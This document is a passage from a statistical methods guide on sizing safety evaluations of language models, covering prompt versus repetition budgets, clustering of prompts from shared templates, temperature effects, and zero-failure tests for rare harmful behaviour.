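The subtraction in the last step is needed because a share based on five runs still contains random noise, which makes the prompts look more different than they are. With the running example's true values and K = 5, the variance in step 3 would be about 0.036, although ω² is 0.02. A planner who used 0.036 for a study with ten repetitions would run 57% more prompts than necessary. Miller omits the subtraction because his method assumes that K is large. Wang tested the effect of the subtraction on a maths benchmark with five answers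 per question. Without it, the estimated variance was off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

Overall scores are a poor substitute for prompt-level results when estimating answer noise. An evaluator could run the whole benchmark five times and use the variance of the five averages, but in Wang's example with 100 questions, this estimate has about 500 times the variance of one based on the individual answers.

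If no repeated runs exist, a rule of thumb can help. Wang examined more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the total variance of a paired difference, with one answer per prompt, is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is one model's average score. For Model A, with a failure rate of 10%, this gives 0.09, close to the 0.10 in the running example. The rule comes entirely from tests that score whether answers are correct, so it needs checking before anyone relies on it for harmful behaviour.

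When failures are rare, a small pilot doesn't estimate the noise much better than it estimates the difference. In 50 prompts, the planner should expect A and B to disagree on about five, but could easily see anything from two to nine disagreements. The estimate of V would then range from about 0.04 to 0.18, and the number of prompts needed for 80% power from about 125 to 565. Trial statisticians sometimes inflate the pilot's standard deviation to be safe. *Sample size requirements to estimate key design parameters* describes an adjustment that gives the main study its intended power with 80% certainty. With this adjustment, however, 80% of the planned studies are larger than they need to be, by up to 50% for the smallest pilots. A Bayesian planner can get the same protection from a prior on V.

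### Prompts that share a source

All these formulas assume that prompts are independent. But evaluators often write several variants of one scenario or fill one template with different details, and a model that fails on one variant will tend to fail on the others.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance. It is the share of the total variance that lies between sources, or equivalently the correlation between two prompts from the same source. If ρ is 0, prompts from one template are no more alike than any others, and if it is 1, the second prompt from a template adds nothing. With m prompts from each source, the variance of the average grows by a factor called the design effect:

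design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The factor arises because each prompt is correlated with the m − 1 others from its source, so even a small correlation ρ can matter when m is large. *Sample size calculations for pilot cluster-randomised controlled trial* notes that ρ is often below 0.03 in trials that assign whole clinics or schools to a treatment, yet can greatly affect their power. In language benchmarks, ρ can be much higher. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error. With about 16 questions per passage, that implies a ρ of roughly 0.5.

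A comparison of two models depends on the ρ of the paired differences, which may be lower than the ρ of either model's own scores because pairing removes shared difficulty. Suppose it is 0.2 in the running example and the evaluator writes ten variants of each scenario. The design effect is then 2.8, so 80% power for a 5-point difference takes about 880 prompts from 88 scenarios instead of 314 independent prompts. With only 31 scenarios, no number of variants would be enough, because each scenario is worth at most 1/ρ, or five, independent prompts.

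### Qiu's test of advance predictions

The design effect is an old formula from survey sampling, but until recently there was little evidence on how well planners could predict it for language models. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated ρ from part of the data, used it to predict how much a score's standard deviation would grow if the same number of problems came from fewer sources, and checked the prediction on the rest of the data.

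The first benchmark was GSM-Symbolic, which turns school maths questions into templates with many variants. A small maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, answered 100 problems in each evaluation. The pilots used templates from 15 of the original questions, and the held-out data came from the other 85. The ratios compare each design with one that uses 100 different templates, and they are medians over 20 ways of splitting the questions.

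| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score | Ordinary 95% intervals that held the true score | Predicted ratio | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | – | – |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 3.49 | 3.52 |

The pilot estimate of ρ was 0.74, so variants of a template added very little information. With ten templates, the ordinary 95% interval covered the true value only slightly more than half the time. Errors on individual splits ranged from −13% to +16%, so a single planner should expect less accuracy than the medians suggest. Errors were much larger for pilots with only six questions, ranging from −38% to +20%.

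The second benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, whose software-repair tasks come from 12 code repositories. The pilot cost nothing, because developers had already published task-by-task results for their systems. Qiu picked ten of these submissions at random, predicted the ratios for evaluations of 40 tasks, and compared the predictions with the median of the other 119.

| Repositories × tasks from each | Predicted ratio | Measured ratio |
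|---|---|---|
| 8 × 5 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 4 × 10 | 1.13 | 1.10 |
| 2 × 20 | 1.27 | 1.25 |
| 1 × 40 | 1.24 | 1.16 |

With two or more repositories, the predictions were within 3% of the measured median, and using three submissions worked nearly as well as using ten. Repositories mattered much less than templates, with a ρ of about 0.04, but 40 tasks from two repositories still gave only as much information as about 26 tasks drawn at random.

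However, ρ varied across individual systems from 0.007 to 0.073, and with two repositories the middle half of the measured ratios ran from 1.13 to 1.37. Qiu therefore recommends planning with the pilot value, then estimating the new system's own ρ once its results are in.

The accurate predictions also relied on more than the formula 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which alone predicts a ratio of 2.77 for ten GSM-Symbolic templates, 21% below the measured value. Qiu added finite-population corrections, which account for an evaluation sampling a large share of the available sources. An evaluation that draws eight of ten repositories, for example, has little chance of drawing an unrepresentative set. These corrections are appropriate for estimating the score on the existing pool of problems, as Qiu does. A safety evaluator who wants to generalise to scenarios not yet written should leave them out, for the same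 reason that ω² stays in the formula for the wider population.

Qiu used the simple formula to correct the intervals after the evaluation, multiplying their width by the square root of the design effect. This raised coverage to between 93% and 98% on GSM-Symbolic when problems shared templates. Estimating the clustering from the evaluation itself worked less well. When Qiu repeatedly resampled whole repositories, 53% of the intervals contained the true score if the evaluation had two repositories, and none did if it had one.

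The method failed for pass@16, the probability that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. This measure matters for safety because an attacker who can retry a harmful request 16 times needs only one success. The pilot estimates of ρ ranged from 0 to 0.61 depending on the split, and the widened intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time with 20 templates and 76% with 10. Larger pilots helped a little. Qiu suspects that the pilots had too few variants per template, or that the simple formula omits something important for this measure, but could not tell which explanation was right.

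Two mistakes that Qiu reports are easy to repeat in safety work. An early version of the analysis let templates from the same original question into both the pilot and the held-out data, which made the pass@16 intervals look better than they were. An evaluator who rewrites harmful requests in several ways should keep all versions of a request in the same set. On another maths benchmark, grouping problems by subject and difficulty also gave a high ρ, but the problem disappeared once every evaluation had the same mix of subjects and difficulty levels. A safety evaluator should fix the mix of harm categories before calculating ρ for scenarios.

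Both main benchmarks measure capability, and the GSM-Symbolic results come from one small model. Qiu also studied single scores, not paired differences. Refusals and harmful answers may not cluster to the same degree, but a developer can use the study's procedure to find out. A pilot should cover at least 15 sources, with several prompts from each. Pilots of clinical trials usually have fewer groups, with an average of eight according to *Sample size determination for external pilot cluster randomised trials*. A pilot this large can also require more model calls than the evaluation it is meant to plan. On GSM-Symbolic it took 2,560 calls, compared with 1,600 for one evaluation, so it is worthwhile only if the developer reuses the estimate.

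### When earlier models are a poor guide

Earlier results can mislead when the new model differs in kind from the earlier ones. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) used old models to choose a few benchmarks whose scores would predict the rest. On HELM Lite, a collection of language tests, new models' scores were harder to predict than those of randomly chosen models under every selection method, even after a correction for their different average scores. Model B's results could be similarly hard to predict if its developer has changed the safety training or turned a chatbot into an agent that uses tools.

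The main source of noise can also change with how models sample their answers. On a programming benchmark, Wang found that differences between questions accounted for most of the variance at a low temperature (a setting that makes word choice less random), while answer noise accounted for most of it at a high temperature. The total variance stayed about the same. Estimates of ω² and σ² from one temperature can therefore suggest the wrong K for another.

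Old prompts may also have become too easy. Suppose A now fails on 1% of an old prompt set and B on 0.5%. The variance V on those prompts is at most about 0.015. A planner who used this variance with an expected difference of 5 points on newer, harder prompts would choose 47 prompts instead of 314.

The opposite problem arises when developers build a pilot from prompts on which the old model has already failed. In the running example, A would fail on about half of these prompts if it answered them again, because some of the original failures happened by chance. B would fail on about 24%. The pilot would show an improvement of 26 points, although the true difference across all prompts is 5. A pilot should use prompts drawn the same way as those in the main evaluation.

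Widening the distribution for earlier updates reduces the influence of history, but it also gives the pilot more weight, which can make the plan less cautious. If the developer doubles that distribution's standard deviation from 4 to 8 points, the combined mean rises from 5.0 to 5.7 points and the number of prompts needed for 80% assurance falls slightly, from 733 to about 725. To be more cautious, the developer has to widen the final prior or use a mixture. A mixture might give 80% probability to N(0.05, 0.03²) and 20% to a distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 5 points, to allow for the possibility that B is unlike its predecessors.

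| Design prior | Prompts for 80% assurance | Assurance with 733 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot estimate taken as certain, 6.3 points | 198 | over 99.9% |
| Pilot alone, N(0.063, 0.045²) | about 680 | 81% |
| Earlier updates and pilot, N(0.05, 0.03²) | 733 | 80% |
| The same, widened to N(0.05, 0.04²) | about 1,560 | 74% |
| Mixture with a 20% chance that B is unlike its predecessors | about 3,000 | 71% |
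| Earlier updates alone, N(0.04, 0.04²) | about 9,900 | 66% |

In every row that allows for uncertainty about the difference, 733 prompts give an assurance of between 66% and 81%, even though the middle column varies by a factor of 50. Disagreement about the prior therefore matters much less when the planner compares assurance at a size the developer can afford than when the planner compares the sizes needed to reach 80%. Only the row that takes the pilot's 6.3 points as the truth would seriously mislead the developer.

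## Dividing a budget between prompts and repetitions

Most of the plans so far use one repetition per prompt. An evaluator could instead run fewer prompts several times each, and the better choice depends mainly on what a new prompt costs. Write σ² = σ²_A + σ²_B for the combined answer noise of the two models. With n prompts and K repetitions, the variance of the estimated difference is, as before,

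(ω² + σ²/K) / n.

In the running example, ω² is 0.02 and σ² is 0.08, so answer noise makes up four fifths of the variance at one repetition. Even that large a share is not a good reason to repeat every prompt if new prompts are free.

### When new prompts are free

Suppose the evaluator can afford R runs in total. Two models and K repetitions leave enough for n = R/(2K) prompts, and the variance becomes

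2(Kω² + σ²) / R.

K now multiplies ω², so every extra repetition makes the estimate worse, and K = 1 is best whatever the noise levels are.

A budget of 628 runs gives 80% power to detect a 5-point difference if each model answers 314 prompts once. Power falls to 72% if each model answers 157 prompts twice, and to less than 40% if each answers 31 prompts ten times.

*Agentic RAG Evaluation* (Ning, Li and Kong, 2026) tested this trade-off on agents that search the web before answering a question. It compared agents that plan all their queries in advance with agents that adapt each query to earlier results. The evaluation could spend tokens on more questions, more search attempts per question, or more answers from the same retrieved documents. Three designs each used about 34 million tokens.

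| Questions | Search attempts per question | Answers per attempt | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 446 | 2 | 1 | 1.03 points |
| 298 | 3 | 1 | 1.18 points |
| 174 | 2 | 5 | 1.54 points |

The design with the most questions had a standard error 33% below that of the design with five answers and 12.6% below that of the one with a third search attempt. The five-answer design did worst partly because it repeated only the last step of the agent's work, so differences between searches remained. A safety evaluator who saves an agent's work and resamples only its final action would have the same problem.

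The ranking was less clear in dollars. Provider discounts for cached text and the price of searches both affect the bill, and the data were not enough to determine whether more questions or more answers to each question gave better value for money. The questions also came from existing collections, so nobody had to pay for writing them.

### When each new prompt costs money

Safety prompts are often expensive to create, because a chemist may have to check that a request is dangerous, or an engineer may have to build a working computer network for an agent to attack. Let c_p be the cost of one new prompt and c_r the cost of one run, including grading. Each prompt costs c_p + 2Kc_r in total, because both models answer it K times.

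The number of prompts needed for a given power is proportional to ω² + σ²/K, so the total cost is proportional to

(ω² + σ²/K)(c_p + 2Kc_r) = ω²c_p + 2σ²c_r + 2Kc_rω² + σ²c_p/K.

K doesn't appear in the first two terms. The third term grows with K and the fourth shrinks, and their sum is smallest where they are equal:

K* = √( c_pσ² / (2c_rω²) ).

The same K also minimises the standard error for a fixed budget, because both problems minimise the same product. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) derives this rule for a single model, where the 2 drops out.

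In the running example, suppose a new prompt costs $20. If a run costs $0.50, K* is √80, or about 9. If a run costs $10, K* is 2. The table shows the cost of reaching 80% power to detect a 5-point difference for each choice of K.

| K | Prompts | Runs, both models | Cost with $0.50 runs | Cost with $10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 314 | 628 | $6,594 | $12,560 |
| 2 | 189 | 756 | $4,158 | $11,340 |
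| 3 | 147 | 882 | $3,381 | $11,760 |
| 5 | 114 | 1,140 | $2,850 | $13,680 |
| 9 | 91 | 1,638 | $2,639 | $18,200 |
| 20 | 76 | 3,040 | $3,040 | $31,920 |

When runs are cheap, running each prompt nine times costs $2,639, compared with $6,594 for running each prompt once, because the developer writes 223 fewer prompts. When each run costs $10, nine repetitions cost $18,200, which is $5,640 more than running each prompt once. Two repetitions cost the least at that price, but they save only about 10%.

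Because K has to be a whole number, going from K to K + 1 repetitions is worthwhile only if K*² is larger than K(K + 1), as multiplying out the two costs shows. A second repetition therefore requires K*² above 2. In the running example, that happens when a new prompt costs more than one run. For their coding benchmark, Zhou and colleagues calculate that repetition becomes worthwhile once a problem costs about 3.5 runs, but that is where K* reaches 1. A second run becomes worthwhile only when a problem costs about 7 runs.

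Miller instead suggests raising K until σ²/K is much smaller than ω², which would take perhaps 40 repetitions per prompt in the running example. Beyond that point, further repetitions do little to reduce the noise. But the rule doesn't account for the price of each run, and at $10 per run, 40 repetitions per prompt would cost more than $55,000.

K* also depends on noise estimates that can be badly wrong. On 48 questions, Ning and colleagues estimated how much of the noise came from differences between questions and how much from differences between search attempts. With two attempts per question, the shares were 69.5% and 16.5%. With five attempts on the same questions, they were 31.6% and 55.0%. Other things being equal, K* would be 2.7 times as large with the second pair of estimates as with the first.

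The cost changes slowly near the optimum. If the planner whose runs cost $0.50 each chose 3 or 24 repetitions instead of 9, the evaluation would cost about a quarter more. A planner unsure of K* should favour fewer repetitions when runs are expensive, as the last column of the table shows.

The formula assumes independent prompts, so the low price of machine-written variants of one scenario is misleading.

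### When the prompts are fixed

Often the evaluator can't add prompts at any price, because the benchmark is finished or the experts who wrote it have moved on. Repetitions are then the only way to increase power. For a benchmark of 100 prompts with the running example's noise, the smallest differences that the evaluation detects with 80% power are:

| K | Runs, both models | Wider population | These exact prompts |
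|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 8.9 points | 7.9 points |
| 2 | 400 | 6.9 points | 5.6 points |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5.3 points | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 2,000 | 4.7 points | 2.5 points |
| 100 | 20,000 | 4.0 points | 0.8 points |
| no limit | – | 4.0 points | 0 |

Running each prompt ten times instead of once reduces the detectable difference for the wider population from 8.9 to 4.7 points. Further repetitions help little, because ω² keeps the detectable difference above 4.0 points however many are run. This limit doesn't apply if only these 100 prompts matter, because ω² then drops out of the calculation.

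With these 100 prompts, seven repetitions are enough to detect a 5-point difference in the wider population. That takes 1,400 runs, compared with 628 for 314 prompts. At $10 per run, the extra 772 runs cost $7,720, so adding 214 prompts is cheaper if they cost less than about $36 each. With 62 prompts or fewer, no number of repetitions would give 80% power to detect a 5-point difference.

*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) reports a floor of this kind. The study measured how much agents' scores changed when a model revised its own harness, the software that connects the model to its task. It followed 27 independent lineages of revisions, which play the role of prompts here because each has its own true change. The smallest average change the study could detect with 80% power was about 6.7 points, and unlimited repeat runs of every version would have lowered this only to 5.9 points.

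That estimate depends on an untested assumption that a single version's score has a standard deviation of 4 points between runs. If the standard deviation was 8 points, unlimited repeats would have reduced the detectable change to 2.1 points. The study could instead have added lineages, at an average of $671 each. A total of 126 lineages would have cost about $85,000 and made a change of about 3 points detectable.

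Some errors do not shrink with more prompts or more repetitions. If a language model grades the answers, it may systematically give one model lower scores than another for equally good answers. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that only additional judges reduce this error.

Even an evaluator who cares only about the exact prompts in a benchmark needs some repetitions to show how precise the score is. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each. If a model always gives the same result on the same task, one run per task gives the exact score. But the evaluator can't know this from one run per task, so the interval has to allow for the possibility that the other four runs would differ.

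Cheng and colleagues propose running every task once and a random quarter of the tasks a second time. If the two results rarely disagree, the interval can be narrow. With 1,100 runs in all, this method gave narrower intervals than 1,100 randomly chosen runs for 15 of 16 model configurations, by a median of 30.6%. It did much worse on records of agents at work, where it gave narrower intervals in only 6 of 144 conditions. On the coding benchmark, skipping some tasks to repeat others more often gave intervals about 30% wider than those from randomly chosen runs.

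One run per prompt is enough to calculate a valid interval for the wider population, because the observed variance of the paired differences across prompts already includes both ω² and σ².

### How much noise repetitions remove in practice

The value of repetitions depends on the ratio of σ² to ω². To measure this ratio, Wang collected question-level results from many models and compared every pair of models on the same benchmark. Where models had answered each question several times, Wang split the variance of each paired difference into prediction noise (σ² here) and data noise (ω²).

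Prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems that models had answered about 1,000 times each, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half the standard error from prediction noise, so ω² was typically less than a quarter of σ². In the running example, ω² is exactly a quarter of σ².

Wang suggests that models share many of their strengths and weaknesses because they learn from similar data with similar methods. Pairing therefore removes most of the data noise but none of the prediction noise.

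The effect is large on HumanEval, a programming test with only 164 questions. The table gives Wang's figures for two typical models that each answer about half the questions correctly.

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores, one answer per question | 6 points | 11 points |
| Separate scores, many answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
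| Paired, one answer per question | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing and averaging work far better together than either does alone, because each removes noise that the other doesn't. The last column gives the smallest observed difference that counts as significant. For 80% power, the true difference must be about 1.4 times that size, or 3 to 6 points in the last row.

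Wang's second example compares two versions of one model during training, both starting from the same checkpoint (a saved state of the model). On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with one answer per task, the standard error from data noise was about one sixth of that from prediction noise. With 36 answers per task, the two would be equal, and the total standard error would be 0.24 times the single-answer standard error from prediction noise. Even averaging the results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference between the two versions from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5, which is close to what the variance formula predicts for five repetitions.

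These results are consistent with the rule that K = 1 is best when prompts are free. Running two models 36 times on each SWE-bench Verified task takes 36,000 runs. Using those runs on 18,000 equally good tasks, with one run per model on each, would lower the standard error by a further 28%. But the benchmark has only 500 tasks, and each new one needs a software repository, a bug and a set of tests. Wang's measurements show how much an evaluator can gain by repeating prompts when new ones are unavailable or expensive.

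Zhou and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from repetition. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems, using two versions of the instructions, and calculated the largest factor by which repetition could reduce the variance of each model's score. This factor is 1 plus the ratio of within-prompt to between-prompt variance. Its median was 1.34, so unlimited repetitions would narrow a typical confidence interval by only 14%, and the interval for the most variable model by 23%. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems.

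The two studies' results differ partly because of temperature. Zhou and colleagues used 0.3 for most models, while Wang found that prediction noise tended to dominate at temperatures between 0.7 and 1. Zhou and colleagues also measured each model's score separately, which leaves differences in prompt difficulty in the between-prompt variance, where repetition can't reduce them. In the running example, repetition can reduce the variance of A's own score by a factor of at most 2.25 (1 + 0.05/0.04), but it can reduce that of the paired difference by a factor of up to 5 (1 + 0.08/0.02).

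The same change would appear in Zhou and colleagues' data if the same problems were hard for different models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini had factors of 1.29 and 1.20, but the factor for the difference between them would be about 3.4 if their success rates had a correlation of 0.9 across problems. A planner comparing two models should therefore estimate the ratio from paired differences, because single-model figures understate how useful repetitions are.

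Both studies tested whether answers were correct, so a safety evaluator should measure the noise in refusals or harmful actions directly.

### Reliable labels for single prompts

Larsen's study of refusals, *The Instability of Safety* (2026), seems to support repeating every prompt. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, five at each of four temperatures. A language model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label across their 20 answers.

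For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen checked how often a smaller number of answers gave the same label as the majority of all 20.

| Answers per request | Agreement with the 20-answer majority |
|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% |
| 3 | 95.1% |
| 5 | 96.3% |
| 10 | 97.8% |

Larsen concludes that safety benchmarks should use at least three answers per prompt, and more at high temperatures. That advice suits an evaluator who needs the right label for each prompt, but a benchmark average doesn't necessarily need three answers per prompt, because errors in single labels can cancel out. If a model fails on a prompt 20% of the time, a label based on one answer will be "safe" 80% of the time and "unsafe" 20% of the time. Each label describes the prompt crudely, but the average of many such labels is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate.

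In the running example, suppose Model A's failure rates across prompts follow a beta distribution with the assumed mean of 10% and variance of 0.04. A single run would match the long-run majority label on about 93% of prompts, nearly the same as in Larsen's study. Yet one run on each of 314 prompts would give an unbiased estimate of A's average failure rate, with a standard error of 1.7 percentage points.

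Majority labels would give a worse answer to that question. A fails more than half the time on only about 7% of prompts, so an evaluator who repeated every prompt many times and counted the majority labels would report a failure rate of about 7% instead of 10%. A prompt that produces a harmful answer in 40% of runs would count as safe. An evaluator who repeats prompts should average the failures directly and keep each prompt's failure rate.

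Those rates matter when the evaluator wants to know which requests are dangerous, as in Broadwater and Broadwater's search for hidden failures. In Larsen's study, among request-model pairs that ever produced full compliance, the median expected number of attempts to get it was two.

An evaluator with this aim may not need to repeat every prompt the same number of times. In Larsen's data, 89% of requests for copyrighted text had unstable labels, but none of the 15 requests about self-harm did. The categories come from keyword matching and some are small, but the differences suggest where extra runs would be most informative. An evaluator can also use results as they arrive to choose which prompts to repeat, the approach taken in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025).

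### Why a lower temperature does not replace repetitions

Lowering the temperature makes a model's answers more alike, which can reduce σ². At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable next token, so repeated answers should be nearly identical. Miller advises evaluators not to lower the temperature unless they want to know how the model behaves at that lower temperature.

In Miller's example, a model gives one-word true-or-false answers, and at temperature 1 its chance of answering correctly varies evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The between-question variance is 1/12 and the answer noise is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more probable answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. The answer noise disappears, but the between-question variance rises to 1/4, so a score based on one answer per question has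 the same total variance as before. Repetitions could reduce that variance by up to two thirds at temperature 1, but they can't reduce it at temperature 0.

Lowering the temperature can also change the score. If the chance of a correct answer varies evenly across questions from one third to 1, the average score is 67% at temperature 1 and 75% at temperature zero. In a safety evaluation, this change can hide failures. If Model A's answers worked in the same simple way, only prompts with a failure rate above 50% would still fail at temperature zero, and the measured failure rate would drop from 10% to about 7%. Users who run the model at temperature 1 would still get harmful answers 10% of the time.

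Measurements agree with the first part of Miller's argument. On Wang's programming benchmark, the total noise was about the same at low and high temperatures. Ning and colleagues had their agents answer from identical documents at temperatures of 0.7 and zero. The share of answers that disagreed fell from 14.3% at 0.7 to 3.4% at zero, but the comparison between search methods did not become more precise, with a standard error of 2.36 points at 0.7 and 2.38 at zero.

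If the developer will deploy the model at temperature zero, the evaluation should use that setting too, though σ² may still be above zero. Larsen ran each request five times at temperature zero, and Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical answers for only 17.6% of requests, probably because of small rounding differences in the hardware's calculations. Between 5% and 12% of requests, depending on the model, received more than one label. Some of this variation came from the judge, which gave different labels to identical answers for 9 of the 154 requests where all five of Qwen's answers matched.

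## Sizing a test for rare failures

Model A fails on 10% of runs and Model B on 5%, so even a modest evaluation produces failures to count. Other failures are rarer and more serious, such as an agent deleting a user's files without permission. Suppose the developer wants to show that Model B does this on fewer than 1% of runs. The developer is now testing one model against a fixed limit, and may well observe no failures.

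### Why zero failures does not mean a zero rate

If B's true failure rate is 1%, there is a 37% chance that 100 independent runs will all be safe. Medical researchers have the same problem with side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing such evidence, warns that "zero events detected" does not show that a treatment is harmless. It recommends the rule of three, which puts the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the event's probability at about 3/n after n patients without an event. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact one-sided limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). After 100 safe runs, both formulas give an upper limit of about 3%.

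The normal approximation is useless when there are no failures and hardly better when there is one. With one failure in 298 runs, the usual formula gives an interval from −0.3% to 0.99%. Bowyer and colleagues point out that the formula produces impossible limits whenever the observed rate is low enough, which for 298 runs means three failures or fewer. The error in the upper limit is more dangerous, because the developer would conclude that B's rate is below 1%, when the posterior probability of that is only 80% with a uniform prior.

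The Bayesian calculation for a clean test is short.

1. The uniform analysis prior is Beta(1, 1). After n safe runs and no failures, the posterior is Beta(1, n + 1).
2. Under this posterior, the probability that the failure rate is below r is 1 − (1 − r)^(n+1).
3. For 95% probability that the rate is below 1%, 0.99^(n+1) must be at most 0.05. This requires n + 1 ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) = 298.07, so n is 298.

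The exact confidence limit requires 299 runs and the rule of three 300, almost the same as the 298 required with a uniform prior. This agreement depends on the prior, because a test without failures contains little information about how low the rate is. The uniform prior is sceptical, since it gives only a 1% probability to rates below 1%. Another common default, the Jeffreys prior Beta(½, ½), puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1 and requires only about 190 safe runs. But if B's true rate were exactly 1%, B would pass the 190-run test 15% of the time, compared with 5% for the 298-run test.

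### Allowing for a failure or two

Engineers have long used such tests to certify products that are expensive to test, according to *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024). But good products often fail them. If B's true failure rate is 0.2%, a fifth of the maximum allowed, the probability of 298 safe runs is 0.998^298, or 55%.

The developer can improve these odds by doing more runs and allowing some failures. With c failures in n runs, the posterior is Beta(1 + c, n + 1 − c), and the required n is the smallest that puts at least 95% of the posterior probability on failure rates below 1%. The table also gives the cost at $10 per run and, in the last column, the assurance under a design prior of Beta(1, 499).

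| Failures allowed | Runs | Cost | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.2% | At 0.5% | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 298 | $2,980 | 55% | 22% | 63% |
| 1 | 472 | $4,720 | 76% | 32% | 76% |
| 2 | 627 | $6,270 | 87% | 39% | 83% |
| 3 | 772 | $7,720 | 93% | 46% | 86% |

A model with a true failure rate of exactly 1% passes each of these tests about 5% of the time. The developer has to choose the row before testing, because moving down a row after a failure raises that probability above 5%.

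Extra runs help only if they let the rule permit another failure. With 400 runs and no failures allowed, B's chance of passing at a true rate of 0.2% drops from 55% to 45%. Wilson and Farrow (2019), in *Assurance for sample size determination in reliability demonstration testing*, found the same sawtooth pattern, in which assurance falls as the test gets longer and jumps up each time the rule allows one more failure. They therefore choose the number of runs and the number of permitted failures together.

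The design prior Beta(1, 499) has a mean of 0.2%. Under this prior, the probability that n runs are all safe has a simple form:

499 / (499 + n),

which is 499/797, or 63%, for 298 runs. This is higher than the 55% at the prior mean because nearly two thirds of the prior lies below 0.2%. The rule for normal priors, that assurance lies between 50% and the power at the prior mean, doesn't apply to a skewed prior like this one.

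The final analysis needs its own prior. The design prior already gives a 99.3% probability that B's rate is below 1%, so if the final analysis reused it, B would pass without any runs.

Wilson and Farrow's example is an emergency diesel generator at a nuclear power plant that has to start on at least 96% of demands. The initial design prior gave an 80% chance that it met this target, so assurance could not exceed 80%. Reaching 50% assurance took 227 test starts with an ordinary binomial test and 279 with a sceptical analysis prior. They then updated the design prior with records from 63 similar generators, most of which had failed on less than 3% of demands, and the requirements fell to 74 and 141 starts. A developer could use records from earlier models in the same way, provided the new model resembles them.

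### Repetitions cannot replace prompts when failures cluster

These calculations are valid only if runs are independent, and repeated answers to the same prompt may not be. In an extreme case, B would always fail on 1% of prompts and never on the others. Its average failure rate would be 1%, so it should not pass.

If 1% of prompts cause failures and the evaluator runs 30 prompts ten times each, the probability that none of the 30 is a failing prompt is 0.99^30, or 74%. All 300 runs will then be safe, and a planner who counts them as independent will wrongly certify the model. Running the same 30 prompts a thousand times each would not reduce this probability. Running 298 different prompts once each would reduce it to 5%.

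Real failures usually fall between this case and complete independence. The next table keeps the average failure rate at 1% and varies the correlation between answers to the same prompt. For correlations between 0 and 1, failure rates follow a beta distribution across prompts.

| Correlation between answers | No failure in 30 prompts × 10 runs | No failure in 298 prompts × 1 run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
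| 0.09 | 11% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 5% |
| 1 | 74% | 5% |

In the running example, the correlation for Model A is 0.04/0.09, or 0.44, so the risk would be closer to 41% than to 5%. The 298 prompts have to be separate scenarios, not variants of a few templates. An evaluator who can't write that many should report a higher upper limit for the wider population.

### Average, worst-prompt and at-least-once rates

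"The failure rate is below 1%" can mean several things when the probability of failure varies between prompts. We write p_i for the probability that the model fails on prompt i in a single run.

- The average failure rate is the mean of p_i over prompts.
- The worst-prompt failure rate is the largest p_i in a stated set of prompts.
- The at-least-once-in-N rate is the probability of one or more failures in N attempts.

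Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define similar measures, called "worst-query risk" and "aggregate risk", in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They also use the share of prompts whose p_i exceeds a chosen threshold, which suits an evaluator who cares only about prompts that fail regularly.

The at-least-once rate, the probability of at least one failure in N attempts, depends on whether the attempts repeat the same prompt. If N users each send a different, randomly drawn prompt, the rate is 1 − (1 − p̄)^N, where p̄ is the average failure rate. If one user sends the same prompt N times, the rate is the mean of 1 − (1 − p_i)^N over prompts, where p_i is the failure rate on prompt i, so it depends on how failure rates vary across prompts.

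Testing many prompts can be much more likely to reveal a failure than repeating one prompt. Suppose two models each fail on 1% of runs on average. The first fails on 1% of runs for every prompt, while the second always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the rest. If 100 different prompts are run once each, either model has a 63% chance of failing at least once. If one randomly chosen prompt is run 100 times, the chance is still 63% for the first model but only 1% for the second.

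| Rate | Design it needs |
|---|---|
| Average | As many prompts as possible, one run each |
| At least once in N, different prompts | The same |
| At least once in N, same prompt | Many prompts with repetitions, either N of each or fewer with a model to extrapolate |
| Worst prompt | Many prompts with many repetitions, then fresh runs of the worst ones |

Measuring the worst prompt's failure rate takes many runs. Showing that one prompt fails on less than 1% of runs takes 298 safe runs, and doing so for each of 300 prompts takes 89,400. With fewer runs, the highest observed rate is misleadingly high. If all 300 prompts truly fail 1% of the time and the evaluator runs each ten times, the worst-looking prompt will most likely show two failures, an apparent rate of 20%. The evaluator can remove this bias by rerunning the worst-looking prompts and counting only the new results.

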